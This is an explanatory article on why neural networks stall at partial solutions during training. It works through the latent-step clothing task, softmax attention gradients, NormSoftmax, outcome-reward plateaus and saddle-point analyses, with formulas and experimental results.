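# Partial solutions in training: when a model learns the last step of a task and guesses the hidden one

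## What does it mean for training to settle on a partial solution?

In machine learning, a partial solution is a model that does some of a task well but ignores a part that the task needs. Neural networks often reach this state early in training and then improve very slowly or not at all. This happens in image classifiers, language models and systems that learn by trial and error. Anyone who judges a model by its scores can mistake one that has stalled in this way for one that lacks the ability.

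Hoffmann, Schrodi and colleagues (2024), in *Eureka-Moments in Transformers*, built a task that isolates the problem. Every image contains two handwritten digits and two pictures of clothing, one at the top right and one at the bottom left. If the digits match, the correct answer is the garment at the top right; if they differ, it is the one at the bottom left. The networks are graded only on naming the correct garment, not on comparing the digits. They soon learned to name clothing but kept choosing between the two pictures as if at random, in some runs until training ended.

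Comparing the digits is the *latent step* of this task, an intermediate step that the task requires but the training signal never grades directly. The *final step*, which is graded, is naming the garment in the right picture.

### Basic terms

A neural network turns an input into an output using many adjustable numbers called weights. Training changes the weights to lower a *loss*, a number that measures how wrong the outputs are. The *gradient* lists, for each weight, how fast the loss would change if that weight changed slightly. Gradient descent repeatedly subtracts a small multiple of the gradient from the weights, so that each small step lowers the loss.

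In supervised training, every example includes the correct answer. Classifiers and language models usually train on cross-entropy, which is the negative log of the probability the model gives the correct answer. Reinforcement learning doesn't provide correct answers. Instead, the model samples outputs from its *policy*, which assigns a probability to each possible output for a given input, and a *reward* scores them. Training then makes outputs with high rewards more likely. An *outcome reward* depends only on the final answer.

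Most experiments on partial solutions use *transformers*, the networks behind current language models. A transformer reads a sequence of tokens (such as word pieces or image patches) and computes at each position how much to draw on the others. Large language models can do *in-context learning*, which means learning a new task from examples in the prompt without any change to the weights. Many also write intermediate text, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. Latent steps occur in both settings. In-context learning may require the model to infer a rule that the prompt never states, and an outcome reward does not grade the individual steps in a chain of thought.

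### The task as a product of two steps

Write x for the input, y for the answer and z for the result of the latent step. In the clothing task, x is the whole image, y is the name of a garment, and z is a location, either top right or bottom left. The probability of an answer is then a sum over the possible values of z:

p(y|x) = Σ_z p(z|x) · p(y|x,z)

The factor p(z|x) represents the latent step, in which the model works out from the input which value of z applies. The factor p(y|x,z) represents the final step, in which the model produces the answer given z. In the clothing task, the digits determine z, so p(z|x) is 1 for one location and 0 for the other.

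A model on the partial solution computes something else:

q(y|x) = Σ_z p(z) · p(y|x,z)

Here p(z) is the *prior*, the frequency of each value of z across all examples. The model's predictions no longer depend on the digits but still make full use of the pictures, which is why it scores far above chance. Hoffmann and colleagues write that their stalled networks "stick with the prior p(z)".

*What Happens During the Loss Plateau?* (Gopalani and Hu, 2025) uses "partial solution" more broadly, to mean any subset of the outputs that a model gets right early, such as the first number in a list of running sums, which the model only has to copy. The narrower case, guessing a latent step from its prior, has the advantage that one can calculate its score in advance.

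### What the guess scores under a loss

Suppose that K values of z are equally likely, that each leads to a different answer, and that the model performs the final step perfectly. If the model ignores whatever determines z, it cannot tell the K cases apart, so it assigns the answers probabilities q₁ to q_K regardless of the case. Its average cross-entropy is then −(1/K) Σ log qᵢ. Because the logarithm curves downward, this average is lowest when every probability is 1/K, which gives a loss of exactly log K. With natural logarithms, that is 0.69 *nats* for two candidates and 2.30 for ten. A model that works out z reduces the loss to zero. Sahasrabudhe (2026), in *Marginals Before Conditionals*, measured stalled losses within a few percent of log K for values of K from 3 to 36.

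In the clothing task, guessing between the two pictures adds to the loss only when they show different kinds of garment. With ten equally common kinds, the pictures show the same kind in one image out of ten, so the best loss without the digits is about 0.9 × 0.69, or 0.62 nats.

When the candidates are not equally likely, an entropy replaces log K. This entropy is the uncertainty about the answer that remains after using only part of the input. In *Grammar Sparsity Sets How Transformers Learn Random Languages*, Hernandez Moreno and Cagnetta (2026) designed artificial languages in which they could compute it exactly. Each sequence has four visible symbols. One hidden symbol generates the first pair, another generates the second pair, and both descend from a common root. The transformer predicts the fourth symbol from the other three. The third symbol is directly informative because it shares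 a hidden parent with the fourth, while the first two give information about the fourth only through their own hidden parent.

In languages with many rules per symbol, the loss fell to the entropy of the fourth symbol given the third alone. It stalled there while the step count grew roughly a thousandfold, then dropped to the entropy given all three earlier symbols. The time to learn from the neighbouring symbol grew in proportion to the vocabulary size, while the time to learn from the whole context grew with about its cube. In languages with only a few rules per symbol, the loss fell in a single drop, even though the distant symbols carried relatively more information. So a latent variable in the data does not by itself guarantee a stall.

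### What the guess scores under a reward

A reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one gives a model no reason to spread its probability. Take two equally likely candidates and a policy that names them with probabilities q₁ and q₂. Its expected reward is ½q₁ + ½q₂, which is one half for any split that adds up to 1. The loss behaves very differently:

| Probability on the two candidates | Average cross-entropy (nats) | Expected accuracy reward |
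|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 0.69 | 0.5 |
| 90% and 10% | 1.20 | 0.5 |
| 99% and 1% | 2.31 | 0.5 |
| 100% and 0% | infinite | 0.5 |

If the prior is uneven, a model earns a higher average reward by always naming the likelier candidate than by alternating between candidates. When one candidate is right 60 percent of the time and the other 40 percent, always naming the first earns 0.60, while naming each in proportion to its frequency earns 0.36 + 0.16 = 0.52. *SanSi* (2026), which describes a decision model that uses both kinds of training, says that a right-or-wrong reward "trains the answer, not the probability".

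Statisticians call a measure like cross-entropy a proper scoring rule because its average score is best when the stated probability matches the true one. An accuracy reward lacks this property because it gives a lucky guess the same reward as a confident right answer, as Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond Binary Rewards*. They trained a language model on questions whose supporting paragraphs were sometimes missing. After training on correctness alone, the model's stated confidence differed from its accuracy by 0.37 on average. Adding a proper scoring rule to the reward cut the gap to 0.03, with almost the same accuracy (62.1 percent against 63.0).

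Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, argue that a policy must commit to one candidate even if mixing earns the same reward. In their analysis, training reinforces an output at a rate equal to its current probability times its advantage, which is its reward minus the average reward, so the more frequent of two equally good outputs pulls further ahead. On a grid with several equally rewarding regions, their standard policy put most of its probability on one of them. The argument is weaker for a guess between two candidates, because their advantages are positive only while the policy still gives some probability to worse answers. Once the two candidates share all the probability, both advantages are zero and the expected drift stops, so only sampling noise can favor one over the other. Collapse onto one guess is therefore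 likely in practice, though the formula does not guarantee it.

### The arithmetic of accuracy

Accuracy on a partial solution follows from the same two factors. Take the clothing task with ten garment classes and a final step that is 90 percent accurate. Half of the time the model happens to name the right picture and is correct in 90 percent of those cases. In the other half it names the wrong picture, and its answer still agrees with the label about one time in ten, because the two pictures sometimes show the same class or the model makes a fortunate mistake. The total is

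0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.50

The *partial-solution score* is the accuracy, loss or reward that a model gets by doing the final step well and guessing z from the prior. For K equally likely candidates, C equally common classes and a final step of accuracy a, the accuracy is a/K + (1 − 1/K)/C. Hoffmann and colleagues put the range for their image tasks at 40 to 55 percent, depending on how hard the pictures are to classify. The formula gives 55 percent for a perfect final step and 40 percent for one that is 70 percent accurate.

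They also ran a version without images, in which the input is four numbers from 0 to 10. If exactly one of the first two numbers is odd, the answer is a copy of the third; otherwise it is a copy of the fourth. Copying is easy, so a is 1, and with eleven possible answers the score is 1/2 + 1/22, or 6/11, which is also the chance level the researchers give. An accuracy of about 55 percent on this task therefore means that the model copies perfectly but does not use the first two numbers to choose which number to copy.

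### Three ways of being stuck

A *plateau* is a stretch of training in which the loss or reward hardly changes, although better solutions exist. Similar flat curves can have quite different causes, and the remedy depends on the cause.

A *saddle point* is a place where the gradient vanishes but the loss still falls in some direction. The function −uv has one at u = v = 0, where changing u or v alone has no effect but raising both lowers the function. During the log K plateau, Sahasrabudhe found a direction of slight downward curvature, which is characteristic of a saddle. Gradient descent can leave a saddle, often with help from noise in the gradient, but the time spent near it can still dominate the whole run, as *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) notes in a review of this literature. Real runs are also limited in length, and whatever a network has not learned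 by the end is missing from the finished model. *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks* (2026) makes this point about staged learning in general. A user cannot tell from the finished model's score whether another week of training would have helped.

A *local optimum* is a point from which every small change makes things worse, so more of the same training does not help. In *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?*, Barzilai, Wolf and Basri (2026) constructed a small example with an outcome reward, in which the model makes two choices in a row. Two right choices always earn the reward, and two wrong ones earn it for half of the prompts. If a model always chooses wrongly, correcting only one choice lowers its average reward from one half to zero. The researchers proved that training ends at this policy whenever the starting model makes the right choice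 with a probability below one third. Above one third, training reaches a perfect reward.

A run with *no learning signal* makes no progress because the reward never varies. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common algorithm for training language models on problems with checkable answers, samples several attempts at each problem and reinforces those that beat the group's average. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) proves that if all attempts fail, or all succeed, the reward contributes nothing to the update, because no attempt beats the average. *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) calls the set of problems on which every attempt fails the "dead zone". Ordinary GRPO solved only about 35 percent of that paper's hard test problems at least once in sixteen attempts.

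A policy that almost never succeeds gets much less varied reward than one that guesses a hidden step. With a success rate of one in a thousand, only 1.6 percent of groups of sixteen attempts contain a success. With a success rate of one half, as when a policy guesses between two candidates, all but about three groups in 100,000 contain both successes and failures. The guessing policy has plenty of varying reward to learn from, and its difficulty lies in what that reward favours. Training can also move from the first kind of failure to the second. In *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), a language model made no progress on programming problems when it was rewarded only for passing every test. When the reward counted the share of tests passed, it rose for about 100 steps and levelled off, with complete solutions still below 0.01 percent of attempts.

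A flat curve can also mean that the network cannot represent a better solution. Sahasrabudhe trained a two-layer linear network on the same task, and its loss stayed at log K for all 30,000 steps because a linear network cannot represent the required combination of inputs.

### Grokking and overfitting

Two better-known phenomena look similar to a partial solution on a graph. One is *grokking*, a sudden improvement on new examples long after a network has fitted its training examples. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers on half of the table for division modulo 97. Accuracy on the training half was nearly perfect in under 1,000 steps, but accuracy on the other half barely improved until 100,000 steps and took nearly a million to catch up. The training loss was already low during this delay, so the network could answer the training examples but lacked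 a rule that worked on the rest.

When a model settles on a partial solution, its training loss is high. In the clothing task, training and validation scores stall and later jump together. Gopalani and Hu ruled out memorisation by drawing a fresh batch of examples at every step, which makes training loss and test loss practically the same, and they still saw plateaus. Grokking, by contrast, depends on a limited training set, and Power and colleagues saw the training and validation curves move more closely together with larger sets.

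*Overfitting* is when a model learns the chance details of its training data, so that error on new data rises while training error keeps falling. It tends to happen late, after a network has found most of the structure in its data. Maleknia and Sato (2026), in *Plateaus, Optima, and Overfitting in Multi-Layer Perceptrons*, describe a single path through training that includes both a plateau and overfitting. In their model of a very small network with noisy data, the weights stay near a plateau for a while, pass close to the best solution, and finally settle where they fit the noise. Stopping training early protects such a network from overfitting, but a network stopped on a plateau is left with a partial solution.

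## How was the problem first isolated in transformers?

Researchers had often seen transformers stall and then suddenly improve, such as when training the language model BERT, but these stalls are hard to study in ordinary text. Nobody can list the steps needed to predict a word or say which one a network has failed to learn. Many words are also so easy to predict that they hide a lack of progress on the rest. Hoffmann and colleagues designed the clothing task to avoid these problems. They knew how many steps it has, which parts of the image each step needs, and what a network scores if it never compares the digits. They also introduced the split into an ungraded factor p(z|x) and a graded factor p(y|x,z) in this work, which they first posted in October 2023 and presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2024.

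### The images and the networks

The digits come from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and are always ones or twos. They are at the top left and bottom right, and each is randomly colored red or blue, so color doesn't help in deciding whether the digits match. The garments come from Fashion-MNIST, a similar collection of small clothing pictures in ten classes.

The main network was a vision transformer, which cuts an image into small square patches and treats each patch as a token. It had seven layers, each with four attention heads, which are attention computations that run in parallel. For comparison, the researchers trained a ResNet of about the same size, a convolutional network that passes small learned filters over the image and has no attention.

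Training normally lasted 300 epochs, or passes through the training data. The researchers counted a run as having learned the comparison once its accuracy on validation images passed 70 percent. Guessing the location yields at most about 55 percent, so a network can't pass 70 percent without using the digits. They called the jump in accuracy a "Eureka-moment" and reported the share of each method's runs that had one and the average epoch at which it came. The average leaves out failed runs, which makes a method that fails often look better than it is.

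### How often the networks learned the comparison

The standard transformer learned to compare the digits in 7 of 10 runs, at epoch 207 on average. The runs differed only in their random seed, which sets the starting weights. The ResNet learned the whole task by epoch 3 in all 10 runs, so the images don't make a long delay unavoidable.

The figure of 7 out of 10 is favorable because it comes from the best of nine learning-rate schedules, which control how the size of each training step changes over time. When the researchers tried all nine schedules with four seeds each, the standard transformer succeeded in only 4 of 36 runs.

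When training ran for 3,000 epochs instead of 300, stalled networks recovered, and networks from all four seeds learned the comparison under every schedule. This rules out a local optimum for these runs and is consistent with a plateau around a saddle point. The researchers point out that longer training is little help in practice because the next jump is hard to predict.

The researchers tested whether fixed positions had caused the trouble by letting the transformer learn to ignore two corners of the image. They made a version in which the digit and the garment in each row swap places at random. The ResNet succeeded in all four runs by about epoch 4, but the standard transformer failed in all four, so fixed positions had evidently made the task easier.

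The researchers also checked that the stalled networks guess from the prior. They changed the data so that the top-right garment was correct 65 percent of the time instead of half. The transformer first learned to name that garment every time, and its accuracy levelled off at a higher value than before. With a final step that is 90 percent accurate, always naming that garment should score about 62 percent (0.65 × 0.9 + 0.35 × 0.1).

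Changing the network's size didn't reliably fix the problem. All four runs failed when the network had two heads per layer instead of four. Four runs with six heads and only four layers all succeeded, but this design didn't carry over to the version with random positions. With stronger weight decay, a penalty on large weights that speeds up grokking, 5 of 10 runs succeeded.

### What makes the latent step hard

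Several variants changed the latent step and left the rest of the task much the same. When the network had to compare the colors of two digits instead of their shapes, the standard transformer succeeded in all four runs, at about epoch 92. When it only had to check whether two garments were in the same column, it succeeded by epoch 14. Another variant used four digits, with one and two in one group and three and four in the other, and the network had to decide whether both digits belonged to the same group. No transformer learned this, with or without the remedies described below.

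Hoffmann and colleagues conclude that the difficulty of the latent step largely determines whether and when the jump happens, but one of their own results suggests that this is incomplete. In another variant, the network again compares ones and twos, but the result determines whether to name the class or the color of the top-right garment, rather than where to look as in the original task. The standard transformer learned this variant in all four runs by epoch 12, compared with epoch 207 for the original task. Both versions require the same judgement about the digits, so how the network has to use the result must matter too.

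### What linear probes found

A network that fails to compare two digits may have failed to recognise them, lost the information during later processing, or never combined the information from the two digits. Hoffmann and colleagues used *linear probes* to distinguish these possibilities. A linear probe is a classifier that researchers train to predict some property of the input from a network's internal activations, while the network's weights stay fixed. It computes a weighted sum of the activations and compares it with a threshold.

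In a stalled transformer, probes could identify each digit from every layer. Some of this information disappeared inside the attention blocks, but the connections that carry each layer's input around the block restored it. The probes could not find the correct location, which is the result of comparing the digits. In a transformer that had learned the task, probes found the location in every layer with high accuracy.

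A linear probe suits this question because it cannot compare the two digits itself. Suppose a probe sees only d₁ and d₂, each +1 for a one and −1 for a two. To detect a match, it needs a total w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + b that is positive for the pairs (+1, +1) and (−1, −1) and negative for the other two. The totals for the matching pairs add up to 2b, and so do the totals for the other pairs, so b would have to be both positive and negative, which is impossible. A linear probe can therefore read the location only if the network has already combined the digits in some way. A more powerful probe could compare the digits itself, so its success would not show that the network had combined them.

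A probe's success doesn't show that the network uses the information, because a probe with enough activations to draw on can separate almost any two classes. In the stalled transformer, for example, both digits are readable in the activations, but the answers depend on neither. A linear probe could also miss information that the network stores in a more complicated form. To partly address this limitation, the researchers also measured how much data a probe needs, training it on subsets ranging from 0.1 to 50 percent of the data. The digits were about equally easy to extract from stalled and successful networks, while the location was much harder to extract from stalled ones.

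The *attention maps*, the weights that measure how much each position reads from every other position, indicated which operation was missing. A successful network attended to the digits in its early layers and mostly to the correct garment in later ones. A stalled network attended to the two garments and gave the digits very little weight.

### The softmax explanation

Hoffmann and colleagues traced this failure to *softmax*, the function that turns attention scores into attention weights. At each position, a transformer computes three vectors from the current activations, using three weight matrices. The query q describes what the position is looking for, the key k describes what it offers to others, and the value v is the content it passes on. The score of position j is the match between the query and that position's key, divided by a constant τ called the *temperature*:

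rⱼ = q·kⱼ / τ

Softmax makes the scores positive and scales them so that they add up to 1, and the output is the weighted average of the values:

sⱼ = exp(rⱼ) / Σᵢ exp(rᵢ),  o = Σⱼ sⱼvⱼ

To shift attention towards the digits, training has to change the scores. The table of derivatives that says how each weight responds to each score is the softmax *Jacobian*. The response of a weight to its own score is

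∂sⱼ/∂rⱼ = sⱼ(1 − sⱼ)

and its response to another score rᵢ is −sⱼsᵢ. Suppose that 200 patches share the attention equally, so that each has a weight of 0.005. Raising one patch's score by 0.1 then raises its weight by only about 0.0005. For a patch that already has half of the attention, the same change adds about 0.025, which is fifty times as much. The response also vanishes at the other extreme, because a weight of 0.999 gives a derivative of about 0.001.

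The Jacobian reappears in the gradients. If g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the output o, the chain rule gives

∂L/∂vⱼ = sⱼ g,  ∂L/∂rⱼ = sⱼ (vⱼ − o)·g

Both gradients are small for a patch that receives little attention. The gradient for the score has another factor, which measures whether the patch's value differs from the average in a way that would change the loss. This factor is close to zero for a patch whose content the network cannot yet use, so training does little to raise its score.

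The measurements fit this account. In the stalled transformers, most attention weights were very small. The few large ones went to the garments, while the digits received low, nearly equal weights. Hoffmann and colleagues call this "local uniform attention", since the attention map as a whole was not uniform. In the first layer, the gradients for the key and query matrices were roughly 3 to 10 times smaller than those for the value matrix, and the keys' gradient came mostly from the parts of the image that show clothing. Training was therefore improving how the network represented the garments but hardly moving its attention towards the digits.

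The size of the gradients is probably the weaker half of this explanation, because the researchers trained with AdamW, an optimiser that divides each weight's update by the recent size of its gradient. If all the gradients for a matrix are ten times smaller, AdamW still takes steps of about the same size. But AdamW can't correct a gradient that mostly concerns the wrong part of the image.

An experiment supports this reading. The researchers rescaled the gradients of the query, key and value matrices in each layer so that all three had the same overall size. On the basic task, all ten runs then succeeded, at epoch 119 on average. But the method succeeded in only 5 of 36 runs across the learning-rate schedules, and in none of the four runs with random positions. Rescaling a whole matrix doesn't change the balance between digits and clothing within it, and the researchers also give this as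 the reason for the failure.

### Changing the temperature

If nearly equal attention weights cause the stall, making attention more selective should shorten it. Lowering the temperature τ, which divides the attention scores, does this by enlarging the differences between them. τ is usually the square root of the key vectors' dimension, or 8 in these networks. Of 10 runs at each temperature, 3 succeeded at 40, 6 at about 13, 7 at 8, and all 10 at one third. This steady trend in the predicted direction is better evidence for the cause than a single successful fix would be. But dividing by a smaller τ also increases the gradient that reaches the queries and keys, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of sharper attention from that of stronger gradients.

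No single temperature suits every network, and a very low one can push nearly all the attention onto one position. One remedy, which the researchers call "heat treatment", starts at a low temperature and raises it to the usual value during the first half of training. Another comes from *NormSoftmax* (Jiang, Gu and Pan, 2023), which had proposed it for a more general reason. The inputs to softmax change a great deal early in training, which makes learning slow and unstable. The method, also called NormSoftmax, divides the scores by their own standard deviation, or by the usual temperature if that is smaller. If the raw scores have a standard deviation of 0.5, dividing by 0.5 gives a position one standard deviation above the average 2.7 times the weight of an average one, compared with only 6 percent more when dividing by 8.

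| Method | Runs that learned the comparison | Average epoch | Runs across nine schedules | Runs with random positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard transformer | 7 of 10 | 207 | 4 of 36 | 0 of 4 |
| Longer warm-up of the learning rate | 8 of 10 | 206 | 14 of 36 | 1 of 4 |
| Rescaled gradients | 10 of 10 | 119 | 5 of 36 | 0 of 4 |
| Temperature of one third | 10 of 10 | 67 | 20 of 36 | 1 of 4 |
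| Heat treatment | 10 of 10 | 74 | 25 of 36 | 1 of 4 |
| NormSoftmax | 10 of 10 | 28 | 36 of 36 | 3 of 4 |

The difference between 7 and 10 successes is weak evidence by itself, because even if the standard transformer and NormSoftmax were equally reliable, all three failures would fall among the standard runs about one time in ten. The earlier jump and the difference between 4 and 36 successes out of 36 are much stronger evidence. With random positions, successful NormSoftmax runs still took about 229 epochs, so NormSoftmax shortened the plateau there but didn't remove it.

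### From four numbers to real text

Hoffmann and colleagues tested whether the problem depended on images by using the four-number task, in which each number is a token and parity decides which one to copy. They trained a single-layer transformer on 30 percent of the 14,641 possible inputs for 10,000 epochs. The standard version solved the task in 3 of 5 runs, compared with 4 for heat treatment and 5 for NormSoftmax. Five runs are too few to rank the methods, but they show that the stall can occur in a very small transformer with no visual processing.

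The researchers also built a version with larger, natural photographs. Two pictures of dogs replaced the digits, and the network had to name the object in one of two other pictures. Which one it had to name depended on whether the dog pictures were identical. A standard transformer stayed at 41 percent accuracy. With NormSoftmax, the same network's accuracy jumped at epoch 131.

Two further experiments used tasks not designed around a latent step. One trained RoBERTa, a language model that fills in missing words, on Wikipedia. Its loss also went flat and then fell sharply, and the fall came earlier with NormSoftmax. The other used Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters from many alphabets. A small GPT-2 model received a sequence of characters with their labels and had to predict the last label. Over four runs, the model with NormSoftmax had higher average accuracy on unseen characters,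 and it seemed to avoid the standard model's problem of sometimes improving only slightly or not at all.

This evidence is weaker than that from the clothing task. The researchers suspect that RoBERTa first learns how common each word is and then how the context changes those frequencies, but they could not check this as they could with the digits. NormSoftmax may also speed up training for reasons unrelated to latent steps. Jiang, Gu and Pan designed it as a general aid to training, and Hoffmann and colleagues cite its earlier gains in image classification and translation.

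### Do plateaus need softmax?

The most direct test of the explanation is to remove softmax, as *linear attention* does by using the raw scores as weights. Gopalani and Hu chose it for their main experiments to exclude the vanishing gradients that Hoffmann and colleagues had blamed, but their networks still plateaued. When they put softmax back, the plateau became longer. Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning in Linear Attention*, showed mathematically that saddle points cause plateaus and sudden drops in attention without softmax. A plateau can therefore occur without softmax, though softmax can lengthen it.

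Softmax attention can also make the transition sharper. Lavie, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Phase Transitions in Attention*, compared softmax and linear attention on a task in which a one-layer network must output the previous token at every position. They studied the solution the network reached with different amounts of training data. With softmax, the loss dropped abruptly at around 300 training sequences, as the preferred solution switched from attending to all positions equally to attending to the previous one. With linear attention, the loss first fell to the level that equal attention allows, then plateaued, and then declined gradually as the data increased. Because these curves plot loss against the amount of data rather than training time, they are better evidence of how sudden the change is than of how long a network trains before it happens.

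A toy model by Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues (2025), in *The emergence of sparse attention*, makes it possible to see what softmax contributes and what it doesn't. The input is a sequence of T random vectors of length d, and the answer depends only on the last one, through a fixed matrix that the model must learn. Let α be the share of attention on the last vector, and let w measure how far the model has learned the matrix. The lead of the last vector's score over the others then grows at the rate

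α(1 − α) · [ w(√d − αw)/d + (1 − α)w²/(d(T − 1)) ]

The factor α(1 − α) comes from softmax. Attention starts out equal, so with 512 vectors this factor is only about 0.002. Both terms in the brackets also contain w, which is zero at the start, so attention would initially receive no signal even if the softmax factor were large. This is because attending to the right vector doesn't help until the model can use the information in it. The matrix, in turn, learns slowly while the right vector makes up only a small share of the average.

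The clothing task is also hard because a single digit carries no information about the right garment. When the top-left digit is a one, the other digit matches it half the time. Attending to one digit is useless unless the network also takes in the other and can compare them. This difficulty arises however the attention weights are computed, which may be why NormSoftmax failed completely on the harder task of grouping four digits.

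Comparisons between whole architectures support the same conclusion. The ResNet's quick success shows that the clothing task is easy for some networks, but a ResNet differs from a transformer in much more than softmax. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested several alternatives on a task in which each output bit is the parity of three particular input bits out of sixteen. MLP-Mixer, which combines positions using the same learned matrix for every input, solved it about ten times faster than a transformer. Mamba, Gated DeltaNet and RWKV, three sequence models that also replace standard softmax attention, did worse than the transformer. MLP-Mixer lost its advantage on a second task, where every output depends on a few neighbouring cells. Baherwani and colleagues suggest that MLP-Mixer has to learn this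 pattern separately for each position, while attention can represent it once for all positions.

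## Why does gradient descent stay at the partial solution for so long?

Even a network with only two weights can stall at a partial solution, and it is simple enough that one can calculate how long the stall lasts. Suppose the input is a selector s, which is +1 or −1 equally often, and the correct output is s itself. The network multiplies s by a weight u and then by a weight v, so its output is uvs. The weight u reads the selector, and v passes on what u has read. Because s² = 1, half the squared error is the same for both inputs:

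L = (1 − uv)²/2

If uv is 0, the output is always 0, the average of the two correct answers. This is the best prediction that ignores the selector, and its loss is 1/2. The network solves the task when uv is 1.

Gradient descent changes the weights at the rates

du/dt = (1 − uv)v,  dv/dt = (1 − uv)u

where t is the number of steps times the learning rate. Each weight changes in proportion to the other, because reading the selector doesn't lower the loss until something passes it on, and passing it on is useless until something reads it. If both weights are zero, neither moves. This point is a saddle, because the loss near it is about 1/2 − uv.

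If both weights start at a small value ε, they stay equal and at first grow as ε·eᵗ. Their product uv reaches one half after a time of almost exactly ln(1/ε). That is 6.9 units of time for ε = 0.001 and 13.8 for ε = 0.000001, or about 690 and 1,380 steps at a learning rate of 0.01. Halfway through the shorter wait, each weight has grown to about 0.03, but their product is still only 0.001 and the loss has fallen only from 0.5 to 0.499. For most of the wait, the weights grow at a steady exponential rate while the loss curve looks flat.

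If the weights start at different values, their sum grows and their difference shrinks. The network reaches the saddle only if it starts with u exactly equal to −v, and even then the slightest disturbance lets it escape. A slight disturbance would not free it from a true local optimum, such as the one that can arise under an outcome reward.

### A transformer with K candidate answers

Sahasrabudhe gave a transformer a task of the same kind. Each input contains a string of six letters and digits, followed by a two-character selector. Every string has K possible answers, and the selector determines which one is correct. The final step is to produce the answers that belong to the string, and the latent step is to use the selector to choose between them. Most experiments used a four-layer transformer with about 600,000 weights and 1,000 strings, which gives D = 1,000 × K examples.

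Within a few hundred steps, the loss fell to 1.01 ± 0.02 times log K. It stayed there, for thousands of steps in most runs, and then dropped almost to zero. Sahasrabudhe defined the waiting time as the number of steps until the loss fell below half of log K.

The *shuffle gap*, the rise in loss after randomly swapping selectors between the examples in a batch, measures whether the network uses the selector. Each selector still occurs as often as before but no longer belongs to its string, so a gap of zero means the network ignores the selector. The gap was zero at first and passed 0.1 nats, on average, about halfway through the wait. The network therefore starts to use the selector well before the large drop in loss.

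The network also learned to use the selector for all the strings at about the same time. Sahasrabudhe tested 200 strings during training with K = 10 and measured the share of strings for which the network answered more than 80 percent of the selectors correctly. That share was zero halfway through the wait and 99 percent by one and a half times the wait. The improvement was gradual, since average accuracy had already risen to 15 percent at the halfway point, from the 10 percent expected from guessing.

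The individual waiting times are uncertain because the paper gives three for K = 20 at what appear to be the same settings: 3,950 steps in the main comparison of dataset sizes, 3,200 in the batch-size experiment and about 8,700 in the discussion of the shuffle gap. In that discussion, the gap rises at step 2,750, which is 32 percent of the longest wait but 86 percent of the shortest. "About halfway" is an average over several values of K and doesn't describe this run well.

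### Why more data means a longer wait

The number of candidates, K, determines the height of the plateau but apparently not its length. With 10,000 examples, the plateau lasted about 1,600 steps whether K was 5, 10, 20 or 36. With 20,000 examples, it lasted about 3,950 steps, again regardless of K. Across ten dataset sizes D from 3,000 to 36,000 examples, the plateau's length grew as D to the power 1.19.

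Much of this growth occurs because, at 128 examples per step, a larger dataset takes more steps to go through once. The wait was 450 steps for the smallest dataset and 8,750 for the largest, or about 19 and 31 passes through the data. The number of passes less than doubled while the dataset grew twelvefold. Sahasrabudhe leaves the remaining growth unexplained, and its size is uncertain. In a separate comparison of architectures, the exponent for transformers was 1.70. Recurrent networks and networks without attention also had plateaus, with exponents of about 1.5 and 1.6.

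Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, found a similar dependence on the amount of data. They trained a transformer on invented biographies, each giving facts such as a person's birthplace and employer. The loss on these facts soon fell to the value a model would get by predicting each birthplace according to how common it is, regardless of the person. The loss then stalled for a time that grew almost linearly with the number of people. These results are averages over five seeds, so they are more reliable than most of Sahasrabudhe's.

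The researchers suggest that the plateau occurs either because the network is near a saddle or because it needs to see several biographies of the same person before it can tell that the facts belong to that person. They think the second explanation is more likely because the plateau's length grows almost linearly with the number of people, and each person appears less often when there are more people. Both explanations could be true, since a rarer or weaker signal also slows the escape from a saddle. The plateau was shorter when some people appeared more often than others.

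Repeating an item within a single input can also shorten the plateau. In the toy attention model of Zucchet and colleagues, attention and an output weight depend on each other much as u and v do. The model's predicted plateau grows roughly in proportion to the input length, and repeating the relevant item B times makes it about B times shorter. Simulations closely matched these predictions. In a real two-layer transformer, both effects were in the predicted direction but weaker, with the plateau growing as the 0.8 power of the input length and shrinking as the 0.8 power of the number of repetitions.

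Ambiguity alone doesn't make a task slow to learn. Sahasrabudhe also trained the network on the reverse task, recovering the string from the answer. This task needs no selector, but at K = 20 the network took 9,500 steps to learn it, compared with 3,200 for the original. This is probably because the network had to memorise each pair separately, whereas in the original task one way of using the selector works for every string.

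### How good is the evidence for a saddle?

The *Hessian* is the table of the loss's second derivatives, and its eigenvalues measure how the loss curves in different directions. On the plateau at K = 20, the largest eigenvalue was about 2.8 and the smallest about −0.005. The smallest became slightly positive after the network had learned the task. Varying the number of examples and the length of the calculation did not change its sign. Successive weight changes pointed in nearly unrelated directions on the plateau but in similar directions during the drop. Sahasrabudhe concludes that training moves around on an almost flat saddle until it reaches the shallow way down.

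The negative eigenvalue is good evidence against a local minimum, but it doesn't explain how long the network stayed on the plateau. At a learning rate of 0.001, plain gradient descent would need about 460,000 steps to increase its displacement tenfold along a direction with a curvature of −0.005, but the network escaped in a few thousand. It trained with AdamW, which takes much larger steps where gradients are small, so the simple formula for two weights doesn't apply. The curvature also varied along the plateau. The largest eigenvalue was about 560 times the size of the smallest at the checkpoint quoted above, but about 12,000 times on average, so the negative curvature was often much weaker than −0.005.

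### Does gradient noise prolong the plateau?

Each training step estimates the gradient from a small batch of examples, so the estimate contains random error. This noise often helps a network leave a saddle, but Sahasrabudhe argues that it makes this plateau harder to leave.

The main evidence is that the wait was longer at higher learning rates, which increase the effective noise. It rose from 2,100 steps at a learning rate of 0.0003 to 7,550 at 0.002, a factor of 3.6, and at 0.005 the network didn't learn the task at all. Smaller batches are also noisier, and the wait rose from 1,000 steps with batches of 512 to 23,200 with batches of 32. Most of that increase is because smaller batches contain fewer examples. Counted in examples instead of steps, the waits ranged from 410,000 to 742,000, a factor of 1.8.

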